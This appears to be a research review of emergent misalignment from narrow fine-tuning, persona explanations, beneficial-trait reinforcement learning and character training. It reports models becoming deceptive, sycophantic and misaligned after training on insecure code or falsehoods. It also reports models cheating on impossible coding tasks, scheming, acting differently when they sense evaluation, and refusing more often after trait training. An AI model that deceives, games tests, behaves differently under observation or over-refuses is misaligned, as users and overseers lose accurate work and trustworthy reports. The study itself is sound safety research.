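A language model has to learn how different sorts of people write and behave in order to predict their text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. They predict how training will generalize by asking what sort of character would give that response to that request, and they expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

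A toy calculation shows how quickly such evidence could add up. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the Assistant is malicious rather than careful, and that a malicious programmer would put a vulnerability into a simple program 50% of the time and a careful one 5% of the time. Each insecure response then multiplies the odds of malice by 10, so three of them bring the odds to about even. If the user asked for vulnerable code, both programmers would provide it equally often, so the odds wouldn't change.

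Fine-tuning does not literally carry out this calculation, and a careless programmer would fit the examples about as well as a malicious one. But the calculation reproduces the main pattern, including the security-course control, and explains why a countermeasure called inoculation prompting works. In inoculation prompting, developers keep the bad responses but change the training prompts to ask for them. Marks and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned on insecure code this way does not become broadly misaligned.

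Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity down into about 2.1 million features, and picked 1,000 that had become more active on the test questions after training on wrong answers. They then strengthened or weakened these features while the model ran. Strengthening the most effective one, which they call a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Some of the o3-mini models trained to give wrong answers mentioned other characters in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona".

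*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model only on third-person stories about human characters changed the assistant's traits, although the stories gave no direct evidence about the assistant. The assistant took on traits from the characters it resembled. Imitation of example responses doesn't easily explain this, because the fine-tuning data contained none.

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete an account of AI assistants the persona selection model gives.

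### Removing and adding a persona subspace

Nadaf tested whether the relevant character exists in the model before the bad fine-tuning, and whether misalignment depends on it. Nadaf had the model write a response, then ran that response through the model twice. The prompt described the speaker as reckless in one run and cautious in the other. Since the response was identical, any differences in the model's activations on it had to come from the description of the speaker.

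Nadaf calls the main directions in which those numbers differed a persona subspace. Nadaf extracted one for each of four unrelated domains, including code, and found that their overlap was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is 657 times the overlap expected from random subspaces, but the ratio is that high because random subspaces of this size hardly overlap at all.

Nadaf then removed the subspace from the model's internal numbers throughout a fine-tuning run on bad data. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Nadaf also added the subspace to a model that had not been fine-tuned on bad data. The share of misaligned answers grew with the amount added, reaching 45.4%.

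The removal result is weaker than it looks because the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behavior, so misalignment may have had nothing to spread from. It is also not very surprising that the model gives reckless answers when an experimenter adds the difference between a reckless speaker and a cautious one. Still, the two results together are decent evidence that the model had a general representation of recklessness before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning used it.

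All of these results come from one model that had already been through post-training, so Nadaf cannot tell when in training the representation formed. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) suggests an early origin, because trait directions extracted early in pretraining still changed the same traits in the finished assistant.

Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad data over four domains instead of one. This produced a greater amount of broad misalignment than the added variety could explain, and more than merging separately trained models did. The persona explanation predicts something like this. An adviser who is wrong about medicine may just not know much about it, but one who gives dangerous advice about medicine, money, sport and code probably has a more general fault.

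### Distance from the training data

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects the persona explanation and argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization. On this account, the effect is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data and weakens as prompts become less similar to it.

Researchers collected 822 real user prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way. Before any bad fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each prompt lay from the average for the training data. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the mean Spearman correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always got more evil answers. The correlation was −0.07 for the models before the bad fine-tuning.

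Distance predicts the answer to a particular prompt less well than that figure suggests. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the noise, and reported the correlation for the model layer where it was highest. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from the model's internal state before fine-tuning, and explained 20–50% of the variation. So researchers can only partly predict where misalignment will appear.

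The format of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues turned bad medical advice into code with the same content, so that a wrong answer about who can donate blood became a program that applied the wrong rule. They made similar changes to other datasets, and changing the format alone reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. If good habits also depend on format, an assistant that learns to admit doubt in conversation may do so less often when it writes code or calls tools as an agent.

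In each fine-tuned model, a direction in the activations separated misaligned from aligned answers. For versions of the open model OLMo trained on medical and on financial advice, these directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. The models trained on advice therefore seem to share a direction that the model trained on code does not.

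Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, add to the evidence that different kinds of bad advice cause misalignment through a shared mechanism. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked each model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, by their contribution to misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. Restoring the original outputs of each model's top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model and had a considerably larger effect in the other two. They tested this intervention on only nine prompts, and none of the models had been fine-tuned on code.

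### Sensitivity to response length

Misalignment can disappear quickly, which is another reason to suspect that fine-tuning changes the model's character. Wang and colleagues used 200 benign examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. A model might switch back to a familiar character much faster than it could relearn good behavior piece by piece.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the second round could make the model misaligned again. They also found that a sudden change in the model's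 parameters, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently track the model's behavior.

Rao and colleagues reproduced the initial misalignment, so their results mainly cast doubt on claims about how easily it reverses. They worked with one model and mostly with financial advice, and they did not show that length explains the recovery Wang and colleagues saw. But their result suggests a risk in training models to be humble. Careful answers tend to be longer than careless ones, so a model could learn to write longer answers as easily as more careful ones.

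### Where the explanations conflict

Nadaf found a persona subspace shared by code and three other domains, while Li and colleagues found almost no similarity between directions from code and from medical advice. Both results can be true because they describe different things. Nadaf's subspace captures how one model represents a reckless speaker before any bad fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' directions come from models after fine-tuning and capture what distinguishes their misaligned answers from their aligned ones. A model could have a single representation of recklessness even if training on code and training on medical advice changed the model in quite different ways.

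Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning completely replaces the Assistant with another character. If it did, the model should misbehave about equally on prompts that are similar to the fine-tuning data and prompts that aren't. Li and colleagues found that this similarity made no difference when they prompted a model to play an evil character, but mattered a lot after fine-tuning. That is good evidence against a complete switch, as is the 6% rate of misbehavior on Betley and colleagues' larger set of questions.

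A weaker version of the persona explanation is that fine-tuning may make a bad character more likely, especially on prompts like those in training. This fits most of the results, but predicting where the character will appear requires some measure of how similar a prompt is to the training data. Similarity alone does not explain why training GPT-4o on the same insecure code has such different effects when the user wants the code for a security course, unless that change makes the training data much less similar to ordinary questions. The most plausible view at present is that the character implied by the training data affects which behaviors spread, and similarity to that data affects how far they spread.

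### Equal rates with different profiles

Most of these studies reduce a model's behavior to a single rate of misaligned or evil answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviors separately. Three are epistemic faults (hallucination, sycophancy and deception), and the other five include toxic content, discrimination and dangerous advice.

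One study fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and compared each fine-tuned model with its original on 3,202 test items, leaving out items from the same domain as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, it also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the test prompts themselves were not causing it.

Models with nearly the same overall rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions had very different profiles, so a developer cannot tell from that rate alone whether a model has become more deceptive, more sycophantic or more willing to give dangerous advice. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between individual profiles may be due to chance.

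For the same reason, a finding that "misalignment spreads" reveals little about any particular epistemic habit. Even the hallucination score measures only part of humility, because it excludes questions the model declines to answer. EMERGE records refusals separately, but a high refusal rate could mean either that the model recognizes what it doesn't know or that it has become evasive.

### Training on falsehoods

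The studies most relevant to epistemic habits use training data whose main fault is that it is false. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They varied how wrong the answers were by asking a model for a wrong answer and then repeatedly asking it to make that answer worse. A mildly wrong trivia answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

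The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time after training on mildly wrong mathematics and over 60% of the time after training on the most wrong mathematics. In all four domains, misalignment was higher when the original model had assigned the wrong answers a lower probability relative to the correct ones. The correlations were above 0.8 on Betley and colleagues' questions, though each domain had only five levels of wrongness.

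After training, the model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but it still assigned more probability to the right ones in multiple-choice questions, so training had not simply replaced its knowledge. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment because the model learns to assert things it still represents as false, and this generalizes as dishonesty.

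Absurdity could also explain the pattern, since no one sincerely believes that the Eiffel Tower is floating in the sea. A second experiment helps to separate the two explanations. The researchers trained the model on a false outcome for each of 12 recent news events, using two versions of the training data. For the first version, they told a model to assert the falsehood without admitting that it was false. For the second, they described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. The coherent version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events and usually led the model to represent the falsehood as true.

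Both versions used the same false claim, so its absurdity cannot explain the difference. However, the two datasets were worded differently, and the experiments used only one kind of fine-tuning. The result resembles the security-course control in that the model generalizes differently from the same false statement depending on whether it comes from someone who is mistaken or someone who is lying.

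Wang and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with these findings, because training on subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. However, they did not count absurd answers as misaligned, and models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers. GPT-4o may also have detected the subtle errors. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise reports that, in four models, subtle errors often increased dishonesty and deception as much as severe ones.

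### What spreads from epistemic faults

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested honesty more directly by fine-tuning models on wrong mathematics, wrong medical answers or insecure code, then running them on the MASK benchmark. In MASK, a model answers a plain factual question, which shows what it treats as true. It is then put in a situation with a reason to lie, such as selling a product that contains harmful substances. A model that contradicts its earlier answer counts as dishonest.

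Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on wrong mathematics lowered its honesty score on one part of the MASK benchmark from 56.9 to 34.3, and fine-tuning on wrong medical answers lowered it from 55.1 to 38.0. On another part, fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but wrong mathematics raised it. Training on false answers in one subject can therefore make a model less honest under pressure in others, though not in every kind of situation.

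Sycophancy also increased on a second benchmark, from 16.3% after training on correct mathematics to 32.6% after training on severely wrong mathematics, although the training data contained no flattery. These percentages are consistent with 7 and 14 answers out of 43, so the doubling is based on very few questions. Other results on the same benchmark are erratic. When Hu and colleagues mixed 5% bad medical data into ordinary training data, Llama's overall deception rate was 21.1%, lower than the 25.7% with no bad data.

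Small amounts of bad data seem to affect honesty in some models more than in others. Mixing in 1% bad data lowered Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score by 25% relative to the original model, and Llama's by 8%. In a simulation of training on user feedback, having 10% biased users was enough to make the assistant noticeably less honest.

Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to be more sycophantic and found that the models became more sensitive to signs of being evaluated. One such sign is writing style, since AI researchers tend to use technical vocabulary and citations. Unlike a broad rise in dishonesty, this change ties the model's behavior more closely to who seems to be asking.

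Epistemic faults might not share a single cause. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reviews earlier work which found that sycophancy and truthfulness had independent activation directions, as did agreeing with users and flattering them. If these habits are largely separate inside a model, training one would not necessarily change the others.

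Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also found that training on false answers shifted the model's internal activity along directions associated with dishonesty and overconfidence. Both the false answers and the correct control answers avoided hedging, so a confident style alone does not explain the shift. But they measured this shift on neutral questions, which does not show whether the model's calibration or discrimination changed.

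### What this implies for good habits

These experiments are strong evidence that fine-tuning on narrow data teaches more than a narrow manner of speaking. A few thousand examples can change how a model behaves in many subjects, and training on false answers can make it less honest about unrelated topics. A developer who trains a model to be candid about medicine therefore has some reason to hope that it will also be more candid about an unrelated subject, such as leases.

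A calibrated model has to vary its confidence with its chance of being right, whereas a malicious character can give bad advice on every question without knowing anything about its own reliability. If training made the Assistant more like a cautious professional, it might lower its confidence on all legal questions by the same amount, which could reduce its calibration error but would not improve its AUC. A cautious character might also make better use of whatever signal the model has of its own errors, but none of these experiments tests that.

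Good examples may also be weaker evidence of character than bad ones. In the toy calculation above, the model initially assigns a probability close to 1 to the Assistant being careful, so another careful answer barely changes that probability, while a malicious one changes it more. Humility could be an exception, because assistants are often overconfident and an honest admission of ignorance might also be unexpected. The next section covers a more direct test: experiments that reward good behavior in one domain.

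The security-course control suggests a further problem with the confidence training described earlier. In those experiments, the model gave a confidence number because it was instructed to. If the persona explanation is right, following an instruction to give a probability is weak evidence about the Assistant's character, just as following an instruction to write vulnerable code is. This is speculative, but it would help explain why confidence training transfers so poorly to new tasks. Training examples in which the Assistant volunteers its doubts might generalize further.

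## Reinforcement learning that rewards honesty and humility

OpenAI's June 2026 study is the most direct test so far of whether good behavior can spread to unrelated areas the way bad behavior does. Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed a small amount of data that rewards honesty, humility and similar traits into an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run. The model improved on most of the 53 evaluations that were not part of the training. It's less clear that the model became humbler, in the sense of identifying when it is likely to be wrong.

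### Traits, domains and rubrics

Jagadeesh and colleagues generated each synthetic training conversation by giving a language model a description of one of fifteen traits and one of twelve domains, such as health, law, engineering or creative writing. Two of the traits are plainly epistemic. They define a truthful model as one that makes the strongest claim it can support and doesn't hide uncertainty to tell a neater story. A metacognitively transparent model shows its assumptions, doubts and self-corrections clearly enough for a person to inspect them. Corrigibility, which includes accepting correction and oversight, is also relevant. Some other traits have little to do with humility, such as "dense usefulness", which means fitting a lot of practical value into a short answer.

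Each conversation has its own rubric, which lists what a good response should do and which mistakes it should avoid. In one example, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease. The assistant has cited a clinical trial with impressive results, but the user can't find it and asks whether it is real and which claims are safe to publish. The rubric requires the model to retract the claim clearly, avoid inventing citations, separate the evidence on Crohn's disease from the evidence on ulcerative colitis, and offer only claims that the user can check. In the sample response, the model admits that it can't verify the trial and describes the treatment as promising but unproven.

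The researchers steered the generator towards difficult cases, with conflicting interests, adversarial framing or uncertain facts, so that a blanket refusal would not score well.

These conversations made up 5% of the training data for the "beneficial trait" model, and OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data made up the rest. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of compute, but was trained only on the standard data.

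### Gains outside the training data

On new conversations of the same kind, covering seven of the fifteen traits, the trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. The trained model scored higher on both truthfulness (0.542 against 0.371) and metacognitive transparency (0.467 against 0.323). These results show that the training worked, but they provide little evidence about generalization because the test closely resembles the training.

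The 53 outside evaluations are more informative. The trained model beat the baseline on 44 of them, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The model did significantly worse on three evaluations, which Jagadeesh and colleagues do not name. It improved on MASK, the benchmark on which some models became less honest after training on false answers.

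Sixteen of the evaluations use data from real user traffic. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, which implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Jagadeesh and colleagues argue that improvement on real traffic makes it less likely that the model only learned to behave well when it recognizes a test. That seems right, but the smaller gain suggests that artificial tests overstate the benefit in ordinary use. The gain may also be smaller because real conversations leave less room for improvement.

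The health-only model mentioned in the first section, which beat the baseline on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations, is a stricter test of transfer between subjects. Its average gain was 11.3 points. Fourteen of the improvements were significant, as was one decline. The largest gain reported in detail was on coding tasks that a model can't complete without cheating, where the health-only model scored 0.400 for not cheating and the baseline scored 0.136. On a test for deception in the model's written reasoning, the scores were 0.663 and 0.595. The improvement on Betley and colleagues' misalignment questions, from 0.840 to 0.877, could easily be due to chance.

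The researchers also trained a model with all health and science conversations removed from the trait data, and it still improved on health evaluations. So overlap in subject matter doesn't explain the gains.

Another control kept the multi-domain conversations but replaced the trait rewards with a generic reward for helpfulness and following instructions. The model trained this way did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. Practice with difficult conversations was therefore not enough, and the gains depended on the reward. However, the trait rubrics were also more specific than the generic reward. A further control could test whether the gains came from the traits or from more precise feedback by using equally detailed rubrics that cover only style and task completion.

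Repeating the training runs would also help. The error bars that Jagadeesh and colleagues report reflect variation between test samples, and they mention no repeated runs. Their trait-trained model also beat the baseline by 7.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, which they present as evidence that the training did not harm the model's capabilities. But it would be a little surprising if conversations about honesty and caution improved coding that much, so the two runs may have differed for other reasons. Luck is still a poor explanation for the overall pattern, because three models trained with trait rewards improved on outside evaluations and the one trained with generic rewards did not.

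### The effect of refusals

The trained model refused, at least partially, 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, it refused 2.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the baseline. Some of the evaluation prompts contain requests for unsafe behavior, so a refusal can be the right response, but refusing a request is a different habit from answering it honestly.

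To separate the two, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on prompts that neither model refused. The trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the average gain was 0.20 on the researchers' own seven trait tests and 0.06 on the other 13 evaluations. The table shows one of the trait tests and six of the others.

| Evaluation | Refusals: baseline, trained | Score without refusals: baseline, trained |
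|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (trait test) | 2.1%, 3.2% | 0.377, 0.544 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5%, 17.7% | 0.613, 0.610 |
| Multimodal deception | 8.3%, 15.9% | 0.617, 0.629 |
| Anti-scheming | 27.3%, 37.4% | 0.549, 0.551 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5%, 30.6% | 0.050, 0.122 |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 3.4%, 1.7% | 0.145, 0.364 |
| Medical questions | 0.7%, 8.5% | 0.338, 0.417 |

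On three of the four tests of deception and scheming (covertly pursuing a goal), the trained model was hardly more honest than the baseline when both answered. It did better on the fourth, deceptive tool use, but still scored very low. Refusals don't explain the reduction in cheating on coding tasks, since the trained model refused those tasks less often than the baseline.

This comparison may understate the benefit. If the trained model refuses mainly when it would otherwise have deceived someone, excluding the prompts it refuses removes its best results. The anti-scheming result is also hard to interpret. In a separate analysis, Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the rate of misaligned behavior on that evaluation was 39.4% for the trained model and 68.0% for the baseline, a much larger difference than the ten-point rise in refusals could produce.

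The distinction matters when an agent's search returns nothing. If the agent abandons the task, it doesn't invent a result, but it also doesn't tell the user that the search failed.

### Cautious wording and real doubt

The study reports no stated probabilities from the trained model, so it has no ECE or AUC for it. It also doesn't measure how often the model hedges, or whether it hedges more on wrong answers than on right ones. A rubric score can show whether a response expresses suitable doubt about a given question, but it is weaker evidence than a confidence score checked against many correct and incorrect answers.

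Jagadeesh and colleagues illustrate better medical calibration with the example of a user who gets itchy, watery eyes every spring and demands a definite diagnosis. The baseline model's answer is classic hay fever. The trained model's answer is that the symptoms best fit seasonal allergies, that an infection is much less likely, and that the model can't diagnose anyone for certain online. The second answer is more careful, but both models give the same diagnosis, which is probably correct. To learn whether the trained model's caution is informative, we would need to check whether it expresses more doubt when it is wrong than when it is right.

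A badly designed rubric could reward a model for hedging on everything. Suppose a rubric gives one point for a correct answer and one for acknowledging uncertainty, and a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. If it never hedges, it earns 60 points. If it hedges only on its 40 wrong answers, which is what a user would want, it earns 100. If it hedges on everything, it earns 160. The Brier penalty described earlier would not favor indiscriminate hedging, because it penalizes low confidence in right answers.

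OpenAI's rubrics are better than this one because they are specific to each conversation. For example, a response to the turmeric question that expressed doubt about everything would fail the requirement to summarize the evidence. But the rubrics' effect also depends on how often the training conversations call for a plain, confident answer, and the generator was meant to produce difficult cases.

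If nearly every training conversation contains a trap, a model can earn its reward by assuming that there is one. It would then look humble on tests that also contain traps, but be needlessly cautious elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known example of this kind of problem, in which researchers rewarded a video-game agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

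Some evidence counts against this explanation. The trained model did better on an evaluation of unnecessary clarification, where a habit of assuming the worst should have hurt it. Jagadeesh and colleagues also report that the health gains were especially large on measures of factual accuracy and avoiding errors, which a model can't improve just by adding disclaimers. However, the model also refused more often in everyday conversations, as we would expect if it had become somewhat too cautious. On balance, the training seems to have changed more than the model's tone, but making fewer errors doesn't show that the model recognizes the ones it still makes.

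Response length might also have contributed. In all six side-by-side examples that Jagadeesh and colleagues print, the trained model's answer is longer than the baseline's, although they shortened the examples for space. Rao and colleagues found that matching the lengths of good and bad answers removed much of an apparent realignment effect, so a similar check would be useful here.

The health-only model didn't settle the case of the lease, and the main model can't either, because the full trait dataset includes legal conversations, so law was not a new subject for it.

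### Resistance to harmful prompts and further training

If training has given a model a lasting disposition, a single instruction should not easily remove it. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by adding a persona prompt at the start of conversations. A harmful medical persona pushed the model towards misleading clinical guidance, including overconfident claims where evidence was uncertain. A helpful one encouraged careful advice that takes uncertainty into account. Another was designed to elicit prohibited responses about mental health.

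Under the harmful medical persona, the baseline's average score on five health and mental health evaluations fell by almost two thirds, from 0.395 to 0.144. The trained model's fell by about a quarter, from 0.455 to 0.336. The gap between their losses varied by evaluation. On general medical questions, the trained model lost 0.07 and the baseline 0.21, but on an internal version of OpenAI's HealthBench the losses were 0.26 and 0.34. Under the mental health persona, the average drop was 0.032 for the trained model and 0.211 for the baseline.

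The helpful persona improved both models' scores by about 0.09, so the trained model was not simply ignoring the prompts. Jagadeesh and colleagues call this combination "selective persistence".

This is good evidence that the model's good behavior doesn't depend entirely on a neutral prompt. But all the personas and evaluations concern health or mental health, and the main training data included health conversations that rewarded roughly the opposite of what the harmful personas demanded. A harder test would put the health-only model under pressure in another field, such as law.

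The test also doesn't show whether the model changes its position in response to good evidence. The closest result is the corrigibility score, which was 0.468 for the trained model and 0.264 for the baseline. That score comes from the researchers' own trait test, and their definition of corrigibility also covers things like accepting shutdown.

To test resistance to further training, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measured how far their scores dropped.

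| Evaluation | Drop without prior reinforcement learning | Drop after beneficial trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trained model still learned to give bad medical advice, but its behavior outside medicine worsened much less. Under the persona explanation, if a model initially assigns a higher probability to the Assistant being careful, each bad answer should shift its estimate of the Assistant's general character less. Jagadeesh and colleagues similarly suggest that reinforcement learning can entrench a persona, and warn that it might entrench a harmful one too.

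However, the comparison model in this test had not been through any reinforcement learning. As the researchers point out, the difference could come from the trait rewards or from a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind. They could separate these explanations by fine-tuning their compute-matched baseline on the same bad advice, since that model had the same amount of reinforcement learning without the trait data. Until someone runs that test, the result is weak evidence that rewarding humility or honesty makes a model harder to corrupt.

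Harmless training might also erase a good habit. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that later supervised fine-tuning on benign data could remove a deliberately installed behavior while leaving the model's capabilities intact. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested only harmful data, but a company adapting a model to its own documents is more likely to train on benign data than on dangerous medical advice.

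### One trait or several habits

Jagadeesh and colleagues propose that broad traits of a model drive its behavior on many different alignment evaluations. If so, a model that does well on one evaluation should tend to do well on the others. They tested this with 33 evaluations of 13 OpenAI models and found an average Spearman correlation of 0.107 between pairs of evaluations. When they shuffled the scores at random, 95% of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so chance doesn't explain the correlation. But it is very weak, and it fell to 0.063 after they adjusted for the models' general capabilities.

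Some tests were more strongly correlated than the average. Models that did well on AbstentionBench, which tests whether a model declines to answer when it should, also tended to do well on an internal test of how models handle missing information. Two tests of sycophancy were also strongly correlated. Two tests of reward hacking were not, so a behavior with a single name may involve more than one habit. In a statistical analysis, the largest common factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation in scores, compared with 15.3–20.8% when the scores were shuffled. This could reflect one broad trait with a modest influence or several narrower habits that partly overlap.

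Across the same kind of comparison, metacognitive transparency had a correlation of 0.93 with OpenAI's internal factuality evaluation, meaning that models that showed their doubts more also tended to score higher on factuality. This doesn't show that training one would improve the other, because newer models tend to be better at many things at once.

The training experiments are better evidence of a common cause than these correlations, because the researchers changed the rewards and then observed what else changed. But they rewarded many behaviors together. One of the fifteen traits, "constraint-honest pragmatism", means pursuing a goal without quietly breaking the rules of the task, which is close to what a test of reward hacking measures. If training on the health conversations rewarded this trait too, the health-only model may have learned it in medicine and applied it to programming.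 That would be impressive generalization to a new domain, but it would not show that learning humility changes other behaviors.

Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations may share underlying features with the traits they trained. They see this overlap as part of their hypothesis, since a few shared tendencies would explain why the training generalizes. That is reasonable, but the results would be much the same if the model had learned fifteen separate habits that each carry over to new subjects.

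Measuring how closely each test prompt resembles the training data would also help. Li and colleagues found that misalignment caused by bad data weakens as prompts become less similar to that data. Their further analysis suggests that the open-endedness of the prompts doesn't explain this pattern for insecure code. No comparable analysis is available for beneficial training, so we don't know whether its effects fade in the same way.

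No independent group appears to have replicated the study yet. OpenAI's researchers chose the traits, trained the models and used many of the company's internal evaluations, so outside confirmation matters more than usual. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* notes that there is no direct comparison with Anthropic's approach, which bases training on a written statement of values.

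The most useful follow-up would reward one trait at a time. Researchers could train one model only to admit doubt about medical questions and another only to follow the rules of medical tasks, then test whether each admits doubt about legal questions and whether it cheats on coding tasks. If both models improved on both tests, a shared trait would be the natural explanation. If each improved only on the trait it was trained for, developers would have to train each habit separately, though perhaps not in every subject.

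## Character training and its limits outside chat

OpenAI's trait training scored each response against a rubric for that conversation. In character training, developers describe the assistant they want and train the model to respond as that assistant would. Anthropic and OpenAI both shape their models' characters, but neither publishes its full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version in *Open Character Training*, so outsiders can now test whether a trained character persists when the model works as an agent instead of chatting.

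### From a constitution to a character

The researchers first write a constitution for each of eleven characters, including sarcastic, poetic, sycophantic and loving assistants. Each constitution is a list of about ten first-person statements about the assistant's character. The humorous assistant's constitution describes an assistant that teases users gently and jokes about its own imperfections.

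The second step is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and the student answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimization then trains the student to favor the teacher's answer in each pair, so the student learns to answer in character without seeing the constitution.

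In the last step, the student produces its own training data. It responds 1,000 times to each of ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. For example, a nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The researchers fine-tune the student on these 12,000 transcripts, which they think teach it details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

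The researchers applied character training to three small post-trained models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. To test how far the effects extended beyond the constitution, they repeatedly offered each model two traits from a list of about 150. They told it to adopt one without saying which, and another model judged which it had chosen. The constitutions describe only desired traits, but the trained models also chose the opposite traits less often. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the "loving" constitution. So the models seem to learn something more general than the statements in the constitution.

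### Telling the model to drop the character

Developers can also make a model sarcastic or loving with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. To test whether training has a deeper effect than a system prompt, Maiya and colleagues had each model answer 500 new prompts, then answer them again with an added instruction to stop role-playing and respond as its real self. They used eight versions of that instruction.

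They also fine-tuned a small classifier to guess which of the eleven characters had written a response. They scored it with F1, which combines how often its guesses are right with the share of each character's responses it identifies. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would give about 0.09.

Models given a character through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs, maintained the character much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The trained models scored highest on average, and the full method did better than distillation alone.

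In a second test, the original model answered a question and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The first answer gave the trained model an ordinary style to imitate, but the classifier still recognized the trained model's character, with an F1 score of 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. After distillation alone, the scores were between 0.66 and 0.84.

Telling the model to drop the character is a weaker challenge than it sounds, because if training has made sarcasm the model's default, a sarcastic answer is a reasonable response to a request to be its real self. The test shows the model's default after training, which is what the researchers wanted to know, but not whether the character survives an instruction to adopt a different one.

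*Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous preprint, tested versions of Qwen trained to be loving, sarcastic or misaligned. It gave each version a system prompt for each of the three characters, and other models scored the responses to moral dilemmas. On average, the trained character explained 78.5% of the variation in scores and the prompt explained the rest. The trained character explained 95.2% of the variation in how loving the responses were, but only 42.6% of the variation in how misaligned they were.

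The preprint also reports that training on tone can affect values. Sarcasm training raised Qwen's misalignment rating by 140 points on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, compared with 115 points for training it to be misaligned. A sarcastic system prompt had no such effect. The judges were language models, which may sometimes have scored a harsh tone as bad intent. Still, the result fits the main lesson that Lambert (2025), a co-author of the open method, draws in *Opening the black box of character training*. He thinks that giving a model a character is easy, but making sure the data match one's intentions is hard.

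### The same characters in an agent's emails

An informal replication in 2026 used the released models to test ten of the characters outside chat. It first repeated the chat test and got similar results, with a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the characters) of 0.86–0.94, depending on the model. It then ran the same models as agents. Each model received a user's task and a long system prompt describing its tools and working context, then called simulated tools until it sent an email. The classifier was given only the body of that email, and macro-F1 fell to 0.29–0.55.

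Part of the character carried over to the agent setting. Models without character training scored close to chance there, and models with distillation alone scored 0.18–0.26. Results also varied a lot between characters.

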